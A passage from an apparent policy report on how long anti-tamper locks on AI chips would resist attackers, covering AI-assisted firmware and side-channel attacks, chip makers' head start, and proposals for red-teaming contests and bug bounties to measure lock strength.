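Most of the times in the comparison table are for attacks by people who read code and tested ideas by hand. AI coding tools can now do part of that work. Attackers broke the Nintendo Switch 2 with help from OpenAI's Codex after 16 months, compared with 13 for the original Switch, so the dates alone do not show that AI sped up the attack. But the Switch 2 may have been a harder target, and it might have lasted much longer without Codex.

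There are still good reasons to expect shorter times. Searching firmware for errors can take years of skilled labour, as it did with the Xbox 360 hypervisor, and RAND defines its levels largely by the number of people and months. If an AI tool does much of the work of ten professionals, one person with a small budget can attempt what once took a criminal syndicate.

Physical attacks are also getting easier. O'Gara and colleagues report that machine learning has improved methods for extracting secrets from a chip's power use and other emissions, and that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are becoming cheaper. AI would help less with inherently slow steps, such as cutting into a package or restarting a console millions of times.

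Chip makers can use the same tools, and they have a head start. They have the source code and can search it before selling any chips, while an outsider usually has to extract the firmware first. This advantage matters most for the boot ROM, which is permanent. Rohlf warns that the head start may not last, because he assumes states will try to steal the source code from the engineers who write it.

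After sale, AI can help the maker write a fix quickly but cannot make a hostile owner install it. Even willing owners may wait weeks for it, as Intel's customers did. A fix also shows attackers where to look, as Apple's did before checkm8, and AI could help them compare old and new firmware much faster. Locks already in use will therefore probably fail sooner than the historical dates suggest. New ones could last longer if their makers search them thoroughly for flaws before release.

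### Paying people to break the lock first

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, in months, of how long a control on AI chips would withstand any particular attacker. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, come closest. They conclude that checks built into chips or attached to them "will likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists the strength of anti-tamper measures on AI hardware as an unsolved problem.

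Tests could replace some of this guesswork. CNAS proposes that the US government's cybersecurity agency run red-teaming, which means hiring experts to attack a system and find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. It suggests starting with a public prize for breaking the security features on today's AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a contest run by NIST. Researchers without a chip maker's help could begin with reprogrammable chips, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, though the results would not fully transfer to a hot, densely packed AI processor.

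A contest would be most useful if it measured the time and chips an attack uses up, as well as whether it succeeds. If the organisers gave a team 20 more chips after it unlocked the first, they would learn how long each one takes, how many the method ruins and whether the work gets faster with practice. The calculations above lack these figures. The organisers would also need to let contestants keep the chips for months and open them, because the holder of a smuggled chip can do both.

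An unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence than a claimed one, because someone might have found an attack and sold it to a buyer who paid more to keep it secret. For someone with 2,400 chips worth $72 million, a method that unlocked them all could be worth many times Apple's $500,000 reward for an attack on a locked iPhone.
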